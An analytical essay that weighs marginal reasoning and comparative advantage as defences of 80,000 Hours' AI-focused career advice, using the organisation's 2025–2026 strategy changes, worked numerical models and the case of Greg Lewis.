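# Marginal reasoning and comparative advantage as defences of AI-focused career advice

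## What the advice says and what critics object to

Effective altruism is a loose movement of people who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit in the movement, gives free career advice and ranks the risks from artificial intelligence above every other problem. Critics object that a community should not steer all its people into one field. Defenders of the advice appeal to marginal reasoning, which means judging a choice by what one more person would add, and to comparative advantage, the economists' idea that people should divide work according to what each would give up by doing it. The dispute is about how to divide a group of people among jobs, so one can accept that AI belongs at the top of the list and still question whether either defence works.

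The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives in distant countries. GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are, was founded in 2007. William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and asked people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement's three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risks from AI.

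MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, with Benjamin Todd. The name refers to the length of a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, according to *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z*, a Hindustan Times review of Todd's book. The organisation has 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, and offers a website, a podcast, videos, one-to-one advice, headhunting for employers and a job board. Its *About* page says it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving their careers towards AI risk. It regards itself as part of the effective altruism community but also writes for a much wider audience.

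### The ranking and the 2025 announcement

80,000 Hours' stated aim is to find where an additional person can do the most good, given how society already allocates its effort, rather than to rank problems by how bad they are. It estimates this from a problem's scale, how solvable it is, and how neglected it is. Neglect can greatly affect a problem's rank. 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what goes to climate change, and ranks pandemics well above climate change.

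The test has produced different answers over the years. In *How to make a difference*, the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, Todd describes how the focus moved from social problems in rich countries to global poverty in 2009, then to factory farming, then to future generations and the catastrophes that could prevent them from existing. AI has ranked first since 2016, alone in some of the organisation's accounts and together with catastrophic pandemics on its current list. 80,000 Hours still calls the field hugely neglected, with fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce the risks. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes even the problems near the bottom of the list as far more pressing than most of what people normally work on.

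For nine years, AI was first among several problems that 80,000 Hours researched and advised on. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site, that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work. Its two main reasons were that AGI by 2030 seemed plausible and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms settled. Existing articles on other subjects would stay online, and the job board would still list other roles, though with a higher bar. New research on careers outside AI would more or less stop. Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez tentatively expected about 80% of the podcast's releases over the following two years to be about AI.

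The focus on AI is broad. When choosing what to work on, staff were to ask how much their work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI. Work to reduce the threat of biological weapons therefore still counts where AI makes those weapons easier to build.

80,000 Hours was more guarded in its advice to individual readers than in what it decided for itself. It wrote that most of the very best ways to have impact with a career now involve helping the arrival of AGI go well, but that it still did not think everyone trying to maximise their career's impact should work on AI. It told readers to consider their own situation and fit. The announcement contains no estimate of how many people the field needs, no target for the share of the community that should work in it, and no way for readers to tell when enough people have joined. It also includes no account of who should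 stay out, beyond the mention of fit.

80,000 Hours comes closest to setting a target in the questions and answers attached to the ranking. It says it aims to help a majority of the people who engage with its advice try to work on one of its top problems, but doesn't want all of them on the top one or two. "A majority" is imprecise, and "top problems" includes more than AI. But unlike most of the organisation's statements on the subject, this one is about its whole audience.

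A commenter on the announcement worried that the change would make it harder for promising people to find their way into other causes, some of which might matter even in a world with AGI. A member of staff replied that work to relieve existing suffering remained incredibly valuable, and that the new strategy meant only that 80,000 Hours thought its "next marginal efforts" should go towards AI.

### What changed in 2026

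The strategy has not been reversed, and most of the changes since have pushed it further. In one small revision the other way, made after January 2026, the organisation changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the version of the announcement on its own website, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. In a footnote, it explained that staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% chance. In its strategy statement of May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) called the largest-scale risks from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It also described itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its focus if it came to see another problem as more pressing.

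The job board followed in July, when its manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager's reason was that AI progress that year had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation". Junior roles in those areas would stay, chiefly because people who took them might build skills they could later use in AI work. Roles in biosecurity and nuclear security were unaffected. The manager conceded that the judgement could be wrong, and linked to three other job boards for people who wanted different work.

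The same post discusses the point that fit matters and that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI. The manager answered that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. This narrows the exception made in 2025. An experienced operations manager at a malaria charity can no longer assume that being good at her job is a reason to stay. The manager granted that any fixed bar will exclude the best option for some people, but accepted this in order to tell readers clearly what the organisation thinks is best.

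The most direct appeal was Luisa Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027*, which asked listeners who worked on other important problems to stop and move to AI safety, and to get their applications in before Christmas. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* of newsletter posts dates the piece to 30 November and gives it the subtitle "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". Rodriguez said that she used to hedge when people asked her whether to switch, because many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture, but that she would no longer hedge. She said the situation needed "literally everybody who can help".

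She addressed the appeal only to people who already believe that superintelligence may be a year or two away and who think they could do the work. She also told them that they could return to their old causes if the world survived. So the appeal doesn't strictly contradict the position that not everyone should work on AI. But the 2025 announcement allowed for people who could work on AI but would do more good elsewhere, and the appeal doesn't seem to.

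### The objection and the two replies

If everyone followed the advice, too many people would work on AI and too few on anything else. 80,000 Hours accepts this extreme case, saying that the world wouldn't function if everybody tried to prevent an AI takeover. The more important version of the objection concerns the much smaller group of people who take this kind of advice seriously. Malaria charities and campaigns against factory farming also recruit from this group, and it is small enough for one influential adviser to change which causes many of its members work on. Every reader sees the same list of problems, with AI at the top. Advice that is right for each reader individually could therefore leave the group badly divided between causes, with AI organisations turning away good applicants while other causes lose people they can't replace.

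The complaint is older than the focus on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Universalisability* (2012) discusses it in relation to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. People told the author that if everybody did that, nobody would be left to give the money to. He answered that 80,000 Hours recommended the path only because of circumstances at the time, and would recommend something else if many people took it up.

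This argument is also the first of the two replies that defenders now make about AI. The advice is for the next person, and it is based on how much one more worker would add, given where everyone else works today. If enough people moved to change how much one more worker would add, the advice would change too.

The second reply is that people differ in their abilities and in what they would otherwise be doing. Those with a comparative advantage in AI work go into it, and the others do more good elsewhere, so a single ranking need not lead everyone to the same career.

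### The ideas behind the replies

Both replies use terms from economics that are easy to confuse. Suppose that four volunteers at a food bank pack 100 parcels in an evening, and that with a fifth volunteer they pack 110. The total is 110 parcels and the average is 22 per person. The fifth volunteer's marginal contribution is 10, which is the number she needs to decide whether to spend her evening there or somewhere else. If she used the average, she would estimate her contribution at more than twice what she adds. The total is relevant to whether the town should have a food bank at all.

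In career advice, marginal impact is the difference one more person makes, given how many already do the work. Total allocation is how all the people in a group are divided among causes or roles. A field can matter enormously as a whole even when one more person would add little to it. For example, everyone would starve without farmers, but one more farmer in a country with plenty of them adds very little food.

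Diminishing returns means that each additional worker in a field adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that this usually happens because people take the most valuable options first. For example, if three people pick apples from a large tree, the first might get 60 kilos from the low branches, the second 40 from higher up, and the third, on a ladder, 20. If a smaller tree nearby would yield 30 kilos to its first picker, the third person should go there instead, which raises the group's total from 120 kilos to 130. The large tree is the worse choice for the third person only because two others are already picking there, so the third person has to know about them to choose well.

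The remaining distinction is between absolute and comparative advantage. Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, have to cook dinner and clean the flat. Ana needs 30 minutes to cook and 40 to clean, while Ben needs 90 minutes to cook and 60 to clean. Ana has the absolute advantage in both jobs because she is faster at each. If she cooks and Ben cleans, the work takes 90 minutes of their combined time, compared with 130 if they swap. Ben has the comparative advantage in cleaning, even though Ana is better at it, because he gives up less cooking to do it. He could cook two thirds of a dinner in the time he needs to clean the flat, whereas she could cook one and a third in the time she needs. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* defines the term as the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost, which is whatever one gives up to produce it.

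People often use "my comparative advantage" to mean "what I'm good at", which is closer to what 80,000 Hours calls personal fit, or how productive someone would be in a job compared with the people who usually take it. Personal fit and comparative advantage can favour different jobs. Comparative advantage also depends on whom one is compared with. Effective Altruism Concepts gives the example of a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. Compared with most of the world, her comparative advantage is in programming, but among the other programmers at her company it may well be in management.

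## The first reply: the advice is for the next person, not for everyone

Each reader of 80,000 Hours controls one career. To choose it well, she needs to know where one more worker would add the most, and she can ignore how a planner would assign everyone to jobs. Defenders say that the advice answers only her question, and that critics mistake it for a plan for everyone.

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum post *If EA ruled the world, career advisors would tell some people to ...* imagines that effective altruists control all the world's resources. They would long ago have filled the jobs that they now urge people to take. Careers advisers at the world government's version of 80,000 Hours would have to look for gaps elsewhere, and for some people the most useful job left might be in the postal service. The advisers would send others to work on problems that are serious today but not urgent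 enough to deserve the next million dollars. The writer argues that effective altruists "are not advising the whole world's resources", and that if they were, they wouldn't and shouldn't recommend neglecting everything except their current top causes.

One reader reversed the thought experiment. People in typical effective altruist jobs depend on others who supply food, water, transport and health care. If the number of those workers suddenly fell to the number now in effective altruist jobs, recruiters would focus only on finding more farmers and bus drivers. Another reader objected to the world government, because command economies have a terrible record and successful large economies rely on markets. The writer agreed and offered a version that doesn't specify how the world comes to divide its resources according to these priorities. In such a world, 80,000 Hours would be more likely to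 recommend working at the post office than doing AI safety research.

### Doctors, hedge funds and the 2025 thread

Defenders were giving this reply long before AI became the main subject of dispute, when the controversial advice was earning to give. *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on a University of Oxford ethics blog, gave three reasons for it. A banker could earn well over £6 million, and half of that would pay for several charity workers. She could also direct the money to the best causes, whereas a charity worker has less choice about where to work. And if she turned down a charity job, someone else would take it and do the good she would have done. The third reason is a marginal argument. It would fail if all the other applicants went into banking too, because the charity job would then stay empty.

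The blogger Scott Alexander defended similar advice in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), using arithmetic from 80,000 Hours. The average doctor saves about 4 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) annually by treating patients. If she gives $15,000, a tenth of a $150,000 salary, to effective charities, she could save about 300. The donation does 75 times as much good as treating patients, so it would still do more good if the estimate for treating patients were 50 times too low. Alexander concluded that a person who wants to cure as much disease as possible would do better as a hedge fund manager than as a doctor.

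A commenter called Bugmaster objected that if everyone became a hedge fund manager, nobody would practise medicine and the donations would be useless. Alexander agreed, but replied that if everyone became a doctor, everyone would starve for lack of farmers. He argued that since people can recommend medicine without worrying about famine, they can recommend hedge funds without worrying about the collapse of medical care. He wrote that finance was the right decision on the margin, and that this was the correct way to look at it "until effective altruism is WAY bigger than it is right now".

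Alexander's comparison with farming answers the literal complaint that the advice would fail if everyone took it, since nearly all career advice would. It is a weaker reason not to worry about numbers at all. Recommending medicine is safe partly because medical schools have limited places and a shortage of farmers would raise food prices, both of which limit how many people become doctors. Alexander's remark about the size of the movement is more careful, because it concedes that the advice is good only up to a point. Bugmaster accepted that the movement hadn't reached that point but, as a programmer, was "always wary of spawning processes with no termination condition", meaning starting programs with no rule for when to stop.

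Another reader of the same Slate Star Codex post explained why this kind of advice goes out of date. Many charities at the time had plenty of volunteers but too little cash, so earning money to donate looked very good. If there were plenty of donors and few volunteers, the best choice might be to volunteer. The reader compared this to a market in which each buyer takes the cheapest item. Each purchase raises that item's price, so the next buyer may find something else cheapest.

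The staff reply in the 2025 thread about where 80,000 Hours should put its "next marginal efforts" applies the same reasoning to the organisation's own work. The staff member wrote that the key decision was what to do with 80,000 Hours' existing resources, such as staff time and the website. Those resources are almost all that 80,000 Hours has, although they are a small addition to everything the world spends on doing good. The reply is therefore a good reason for one adviser among several to specialise in AI, but it doesn't settle how many of that adviser's readers should do the same.

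A commenter in the same discussion applied the distinction to careers, replying to a critic who considered climate change the biggest global issue and put AI around third. Someone can believe that climate change is the most important problem and still send the next recruit elsewhere. Climate work might be short of money rather than people, or it might already attract enough excellent candidates without help from 80,000 Hours. The commenter encouraged the critic to address how much difference additional people would make in his preferred causes, as well as how much those causes mattered.

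The wording of the ranking supports this reading. An earlier version, which a forum user quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, ranked problems by the expected impact of an additional person, assuming the reader could contribute about equally to each. It also listed ten unranked areas as similarly pressing but less developed, and 80,000 Hours said it would be equally excited to see some of its readers work on them.

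### The arithmetic of the next person

A small model makes the reply precise and exposes its limits. Suppose a community of 100 people divides itself between AI, with x people, and all other work, with y people. The good they do together, in arbitrary units, is

2√x + √y.

The square roots produce diminishing returns. The 2 makes AI work twice as valuable as other work when the two fields are the same size. Everyone in the model is equally good at both kinds of work, so it leaves out comparative advantage for now.

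With 50 people in each field, the total is 21.21. A 101st person would add 0.14 in AI or 0.07 in the other field, so an adviser is right to tell her to choose AI. The advice is also right for someone already in the other field, because the total rises to 21.28 if one person moves to AI.

The total is highest when the next person would add the same amount in either field. If she would add more in one of them, moving somebody there from the other would raise the total. The derivatives, which approximate what one more person adds, are 1/√x in AI and 1/(2√y) elsewhere. They are equal when √x is twice √y, so x is four times y. The best split is therefore 80 people in AI and 20 elsewhere, with a total of 22.36.

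| People in AI / elsewhere | Total value | Next person adds in AI | Next person adds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 21.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 70 / 30 | 22.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 80 / 20 | 22.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90 / 10 | 22.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 98 / 2 | 21.21 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 / 0 | 20.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Suppose the adviser tells all 50 people in the other field to move, and they do. The total falls to 20.00, lower than before anyone moved. The first 30 people to move raised the total and the last 20 lowered it. The advice was right at the start, and any of the 50 could have checked it against the original numbers and found no mistake. It did harm because people kept following it after earlier moves had made those numbers out of date.

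In the table, the adviser also has room for error. At 90/10 she has sent ten people too many, and the total is only 1% below the best possible. It doesn't fall back to its starting level until 98 people work in AI. Most of the loss comes when the last few people leave the other field, where they are now badly needed. Defenders can fairly say that an adviser doesn't have to find the exact best split, so long as she stops well before the other field empties.

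How bad it would be for everyone to follow the advice depends on the multiplier in front of √x. If the multiplier is 3 instead of 2, an even split gives a total of 28.28, putting everyone in AI gives 30.00, and the best split, 90/10, gives 31.62. Putting everyone in AI is then better than the even split they started from, as it is for any multiplier above about 2.4. A critic who says that everyone would be worse off if the whole community followed the advice is therefore making a claim about the size of the gap between the fields, as well as about diminishing returns. The claim also depends on where people start. With a multiplier of 2, if 80 of the 100 were already in AI, the advice to join them would no longer be right even for the next person.

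### What a ranking of margins leaves out

In the model, one field can be more important than another without being the better choice for the next person, so a list with AI at the top is not necessarily a list of causes in order of importance. At 80/20, the next person can do equally well in either field, although AI work is producing four times as much value as everything else (17.89 against 4.47). At 90/10, the next person should avoid AI, although AI work accounts for an even larger share of the total. A list for new recruits would then put the other work first, even if nobody had changed their mind about how much AI matters.

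A reader also can't work out an ideal total from the size of the gap between two entries. 80,000 Hours says that additional work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than work elsewhere, other things equal. That doesn't imply that nearly everyone should move, because a large gap can arise when few people work in a field as well as when the field is important. In the original model, with one person in AI and 99 elsewhere, the next person adds more than 16 times as much in AI as elsewhere. At 50/50 she adds twice as much, and at 80/20 about the same. The formula, and so the best split, is the same in all three cases. A ratio measured at one point shows which direction to move in, but working out how far to move also requires knowing how quickly returns fall along the way.

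80,000 Hours has used a method that depends explicitly on how many people already work on a problem. In a past revision of its framework, it redefined solvability as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Suppose that each doubling solves the same share. Going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 then achieves as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, but the second step takes twice as many people. The value of one more worker therefore halves each time the field doubles, and falls to a tenth when the field grows tenfold. Under this method, a problem can lose priority because the advice succeeded in attracting people to it, even if the problem is as dangerous as ever. Whether AI work has come near that point depends on the field's actual returns, which can't be worked out from the definition.

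### What the adviser takes on

An adviser who gives this reply has to keep watching how people divide themselves between fields and change her advice when the margin moves. She also has to count people who are still moving into a field. If 60 people work in AI and another 30 have left other work to retrain for it, she should treat the field as having 90, which in the model is already ten too many.

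In an ordinary labour market, wages do much to steer people away from fields that already have enough workers. One of Alexander's readers wrote that in finance, diminishing returns would enter the calculations as salaries went down. That is plausible for someone who earns in order to give, because lower pay directly reduces what she can donate. In the discussion of the postal-service thought experiment, a reader imagined a government extending this mechanism to all work by correcting salaries until they perfectly tracked the value people added to the world. If extra safety researchers stopped adding more than extra postal workers, their relative pay would change too. The reader called this "deeply sci-fi". Actual salaries in AI safety don't track social value, so someone has to notice when the field has enough people and say so.

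80,000 Hours accepts part of this job. The introduction to its problem list, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), describes the listed problems as those that "most need more people working on them" and the list as "constantly evolving". In June 2025, for example, 80,000 Hours added the danger that someone might use AI to seize power, and placed it near the top. But that revision responded to a new view of the problems, and the first reply also requires revisions in response to which problems people have gone to work on.

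In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI or about its own ability to have an impact. A crowded field might count as the latter, but the announcement doesn't mention crowding. 80,000 Hours also set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach. An organisation can't rebuild itself every few months, and judging by the model, being somewhat late does little harm. But the announcement doesn't state what would count as a sign of saturation, so readers can't tell whether 80,000 Hours is late to respond or isn't checking for saturation at all.

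A commenter called untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to make a firmer commitment by publicly promising to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This would supply the termination condition that Bugmaster had found lacking ten years earlier, though for a different risk. Both tests are about whether AGI is close. An adviser who relies on marginal reasoning also needs a test of staffing, such as how many strong applicants AI organisations reject for each one they hire, because the field could have all the people it can use even if AGI is as close as 80,000 Hours fears.

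A marginal comparison also needs a figure for the work people would otherwise do. In the model, the value of the next person in AI falls only from 0.14 at the start to 0.10 when everyone works there, while the value of the next person elsewhere rises from 0.07 to 1.00. An adviser who watched only AI would see slightly declining returns and might miss the main reason to stop sending people there. This is awkward for 80,000 Hours, which said it would do little to no investigation of careers in areas unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected as a result, and welcomed other organisations there, naming Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Dividing the research this way can work, but 80,000 Hours then has to rely on those organisations to learn when a malaria charity or an animal welfare campaign needs the next recruit more than an AI organisation does.

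Even an adviser who notices the change in time may have trouble communicating it. The best evidence here is 80,000 Hours' experience with earning to give. It changed its emphasis, as its defenders said it would, and started urging people to consider working directly on problems. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it knew that its past emphasis had helped create the impression it was now trying to correct. Some people then took the correction too far and concluded that 80,000 Hours thought earning to give a bad option for almost everyone, or that the community had no use for more funding. It still considered the path best for a substantial number of people. The post attributes the difficulty to 80,000 Hours' large and varied audience. Some readers were still acting on the old advice while others had overreacted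 to the new, and when many readers act at once, an adviser has less time to correct either mistake.

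## The second reply: people divide the work by comparative advantage

In the model of 100 people, everyone was equally good at AI work and at everything else. Real people differ in their abilities, and the second reply is based on those differences.

### Ricardo's argument

The idea comes from the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it is better at both. If each country makes both goods for itself, they use 390 years of labour in total. If England makes the cloth for both and Portugal makes the wine for both, they get the same goods with only 360.

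England could make 0.83 lots of wine (100 divided by 120) with the labour it puts into one lot of cloth. Portugal could make 1.13 lots (90 divided by 80) with the labour it puts into the same amount of cloth. England gives up less wine for each lot of cloth, so it should make the cloth, even though Portugal needs fewer workers to do it.

Ricardo's argument depends on workers and capital not moving easily between countries. If they did, it would be better to move the English cloth industry to Portugal and make both goods there. This condition is less of a problem for careers than for trade, because an English weaver could share in whatever makes Portugal productive by moving there, but nobody can take on a colleague's aptitude.

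In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to people. In his example, one man is better than another at making both hats and shoes, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, and the stronger man 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each pair of shoes he makes, the stronger man gives up 0.9 of a hat, while the weaker man gives up a whole one. Ricardo concluded that both gain if the stronger man makes only shoes and the weaker man only hats. Defenders of AI-focused advice need this version about people. Someone who would be worse than her peers at every job can still be the right person for one of them, and that job needn't be in AI.

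### One person to a post

80,000 Hours adapts the argument to careers with an example of two people, Carlie and Dave, who are choosing between research and outreach. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should go there, for a total of 11. If there is only one post of each kind, they produce 8 with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, but 6 the other way round. In that case Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would achieve more in outreach.

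80,000 Hours defines a person's comparative advantage as the job with the highest impact once people can coordinate, and it says Dave's is research. But Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so by Ricardo's test Carlie should do the research. 80,000 Hours' own percentages lead to the same conclusion, since Dave is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% in outreach.

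| Person | Research | Outreach | Outreach given up per unit of research | Impact lost by taking the research post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Dave, as changed in the appendix | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The answers differ because Ricardo's countries can make cloth and wine in any quantity, whereas each of these posts takes one whole person. The group gives up 5 units if Carlie goes into research and 3 if Dave does. Carlie gives up less per unit of research, but that doesn't help because nobody can hire her for half a post.

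If somebody could, Ricardo's test would be right again. Suppose the group needs exactly 1 unit of research and can use any amount of outreach. If Dave does the research, it takes all his time, and the group gets Carlie's 7 units of outreach. If Carlie does it, it takes half her time, and the group gets 7.5 units of outreach: 3.5 from her and 4 from Dave.

Economists call the version in which each person fills exactly one post an assignment problem. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, gives a similar example. One worker would produce 1 at the first firm or 9 at the second, and another would produce 2 or 11. Under the ratio test, the first worker goes to the second firm, because 9 is nine times 1 while 11 is only five and a half times 2. That arrangement yields 11 in total, but the opposite one yields 12. Heckman concludes that "neither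 absolute nor comparative advantage is the controlling principle" in such problems. The best assignment depends on opportunity cost, measured as how much more each worker produces at one firm than at the other.

In an appendix, 80,000 Hours lowers Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3. The two tests then agree, because Dave now gives up only 3 units of outreach for each unit of research, fewer than Carlie does. The small change matters because the appendix then tries several ways of combining research and outreach. In one, the value of the work is research multiplied by outreach, so neither is worth anything without the other. With Dave's outreach at 3, the best arrangement still has him in research, by 7 to 6, but at the original 4, Carlie should do the research instead, by 8 to 7. The best arrangement depends on ratios when the two kinds of work are multiplied, whereas it would depend on differences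 if they were added.

A career adviser needs to know which of these fits the jobs in question, not which deserves the name "comparative advantage". Most jobs are more like single posts than barrels of wine, so a reader who is relatively better at AI policy than her friend, in percentage terms, may still be the wrong one of the two to take the AI policy job.

### Being suited to AI is not enough

The second reply is about comparative advantage, which is easy to confuse with personal fit. The rule "people who are suited to AI go into AI, and the others go elsewhere" is based on personal fit, and following it can put everyone in the wrong job.

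Suppose that Ana and Ben, the flatmates from the cooking example, are choosing between AI and biosecurity, which is work to prevent pandemics and biological attacks. Ana would produce 10 units in AI or 9 in biosecurity, and Ben would produce 8 in AI or 3 in biosecurity. Each would produce more in AI, and Ana is the better AI worker. With one post in each field, Ana takes the AI post and Ben takes biosecurity under the short version of the reply, for a total of 13 units. If they swap, the total is 17, because Ana would produce only 1 unit less by leaving AI and Ben would produce 5 more by joining it.

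If both fields can instead take any number of people, and each person adds as much as they would alone, the total is highest when Ana and Ben both work in AI, at 18. Biosecurity then loses its only worker, even though neither person's abilities have changed.

Between these extremes, suppose that Ben, as the second person in AI, adds only a fraction of the 8 he would add alone. The total with both in AI is then 10 plus that fraction of 8, which is less than 17 if the fraction is below seven eighths. So a mild drop in returns is enough to make Ana the right person for biosecurity. If she could produce only 4 there instead of 9, the best way to fill both fields would be to keep her in AI and send Ben to biosecurity, for a total of 13. But Ben's contribution to AI would have to fall by more than five eighths before anyone should leave. Talent affects who should move and how far returns must fall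 first, but it doesn't by itself give Ana a reason to leave AI.

People don't have to differ at all to spread out across roles. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours gives Carlie and Dave identical abilities, 2 in research and 7 in outreach, and supposes that a second person in either role adds nothing. One of them, no matter which, should still take the research job, because the pair then produce 9 instead of 7.

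If Ben would produce 2 in AI and 3 in biosecurity, that difference alone is enough reason for him to work in biosecurity, however many posts AI has. He can work that out from his own two numbers, without knowing anything about Ana, and the first reply already covers him. Comparative advantage matters for people like Ana, who would do the most good in AI if they ignored what others could do, but who should go elsewhere once they take that into account. The more highly an adviser rates AI, the more she has to rely on people like Ana to staff other causes. If she thinks AI work is worth ten times as much as the alternative for someone equally good at both, only readers who are more than ten times as good at the alternative will find it the better choice on their own numbers.

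Complementarity can also keep a community from crowding into one job. Direct workers need salaries, so someone has to earn money to pay them, whatever people's talents are. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can produce 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and each Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies and produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they raise $80, which pays for the other 40 people, but those people produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn, even though the Carlies could earn twice as much.

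Without diminishing returns or complementarity, people may have no reason to spread out across jobs. The appendix includes a case of increasing returns, in which value is the square of the research plus the square of the outreach. If Carlie and Dave both do outreach, they produce 10 units of it, for a value of 100. The most they can achieve with one in each job is 50, so Dave should join Carlie in outreach.

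80,000 Hours also applies marginal reasoning to whole communities. In *Doing good together*, parts of which date from 2017, it advises a community to send people to its top area until diminishing returns make the next area a better use of them. It gives other reasons to spread out as well: to learn about poorly understood areas, to compromise with members who have different priorities, and to earn a good reputation through visible successes. Its rough ideal split puts 40% of people in the most effective area and 23% in the next one or two. The remainder would go to research on priorities, neglected areas that might turn out to be important, and areas with a high chance of success. 80,000 Hours warns that any of these numbers could be off by ten percentage points or more.

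80,000 Hours arrives at that split without asking who is good at what. It says even people who agreed completely about priorities should spread out in roughly this way. It then uses comparative advantage to help individuals choose among the areas that have too few people. Defenders can therefore point out that 80,000 Hours has reasons for wanting people to spread out, but those reasons are mostly about the areas rather than the people.

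### Personal fit and relative fit

Even when posts are limited, a reader has to compare herself with the right people. Personal fit is her suitability for a job compared with the people who usually take it, while relative fit is her suitability compared with other members of her community, who might take the job if she doesn't and whose other options her choice would affect.

80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who is a good software engineer and an average operations manager. Based on personal fit alone, she should work as an engineer and donate part of her salary. But suppose the other candidate for the operations job could go into finance and donate even more. The community then does better if she takes the operations job and the other candidate goes into finance. She ends up in the role that suits her less, and the gain comes from the other candidate's larger donations.

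The comparison matters most in a community with an unusual mix of skills. 80,000 Hours' impression was that effective altruism has plenty of philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers, but few people from the arts and humanities. It also knew of people in direct work who could have donated more than $500,000 a year. Someone who could donate $250,000 a year would be an exceptional earner in most groups, but among these people her comparative advantage might be in direct work.

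80,000 Hours once used this reasoning on itself. In its early days, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, and they also considered which jobs they would enjoy. Todd became chief executive, though if they had looked at his options alone, they might well have concluded that he would do more good by earning. They could make this comparison easily because they knew each other and were looking at the same two jobs. Most readers of a website don't know who else is applying for a job, or what those people would do if they were turned down.

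Jobs that exist in every cause add a further complication. Suppose 80,000 Hours' job-board manager is right that fit for such a job doesn't depend on the cause. One operations manager has 3 units of skill and another has 2, and each unit of skill does 10 units of good at an AI organisation and 4 at a malaria charity. By Ricardo's ratio, neither manager has a comparative advantage in either job, because both give up 0.4 units of good at the charity for each unit they do at the AI organisation. But together they do 38 units of good if the better manager takes the AI job and the other takes the charity job, and only 32 if they swap.

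According to Heckman's notes, when good workers gain more than weak ones from being in a good post, the best worker belongs in the best post, so absolute advantage determines who goes where. For operations, communications and similar work, this rule would send the strongest people to AI first and leave the malaria charity with the next strongest. Both posts would be filled, but that wouldn't reassure a critic who worries that other causes will lose their best staff.

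### Greg Lewis and biosecurity

The best real example for the second reply is Greg Lewis, a British doctor who became a biosecurity researcher. He did 80,000 Hours' research on how much good doctors do by treating patients, and concluded that clinical medicine wasn't his best way to help. According to 80,000 Hours, he then noticed that few other researchers in the community had medical training, and that connections with public health are useful for work on pandemics. He thought he probably had a comparative advantage in studying biological risks.

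*Doing good together* considers a reader who thinks AI is a more pressing risk than pandemics but has a background in medicine. Single-player reasoning, which treats everyone else's choices as fixed, might lead her to retrain in machine learning or earn money for others. 80,000 Hours suggests that she ask who in the community is relatively best placed to work on biology, and says that someone who already knows medicine plausibly is.

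In *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in 2020, Lewis said that AI seemed to him the bigger risk, and that biosecurity should be "a relatively more junior member of a portfolio". So he worked on his second choice of problem, as the second reply says some people should. He also explained why a newcomer would struggle to replace him. At expert meetings, he met people who had worked on public health preparedness for longer than he had been alive. He had a medical degree and a master's in public health and was studying for a doctorate in mathematical biology, but still considered himself below average in experience.

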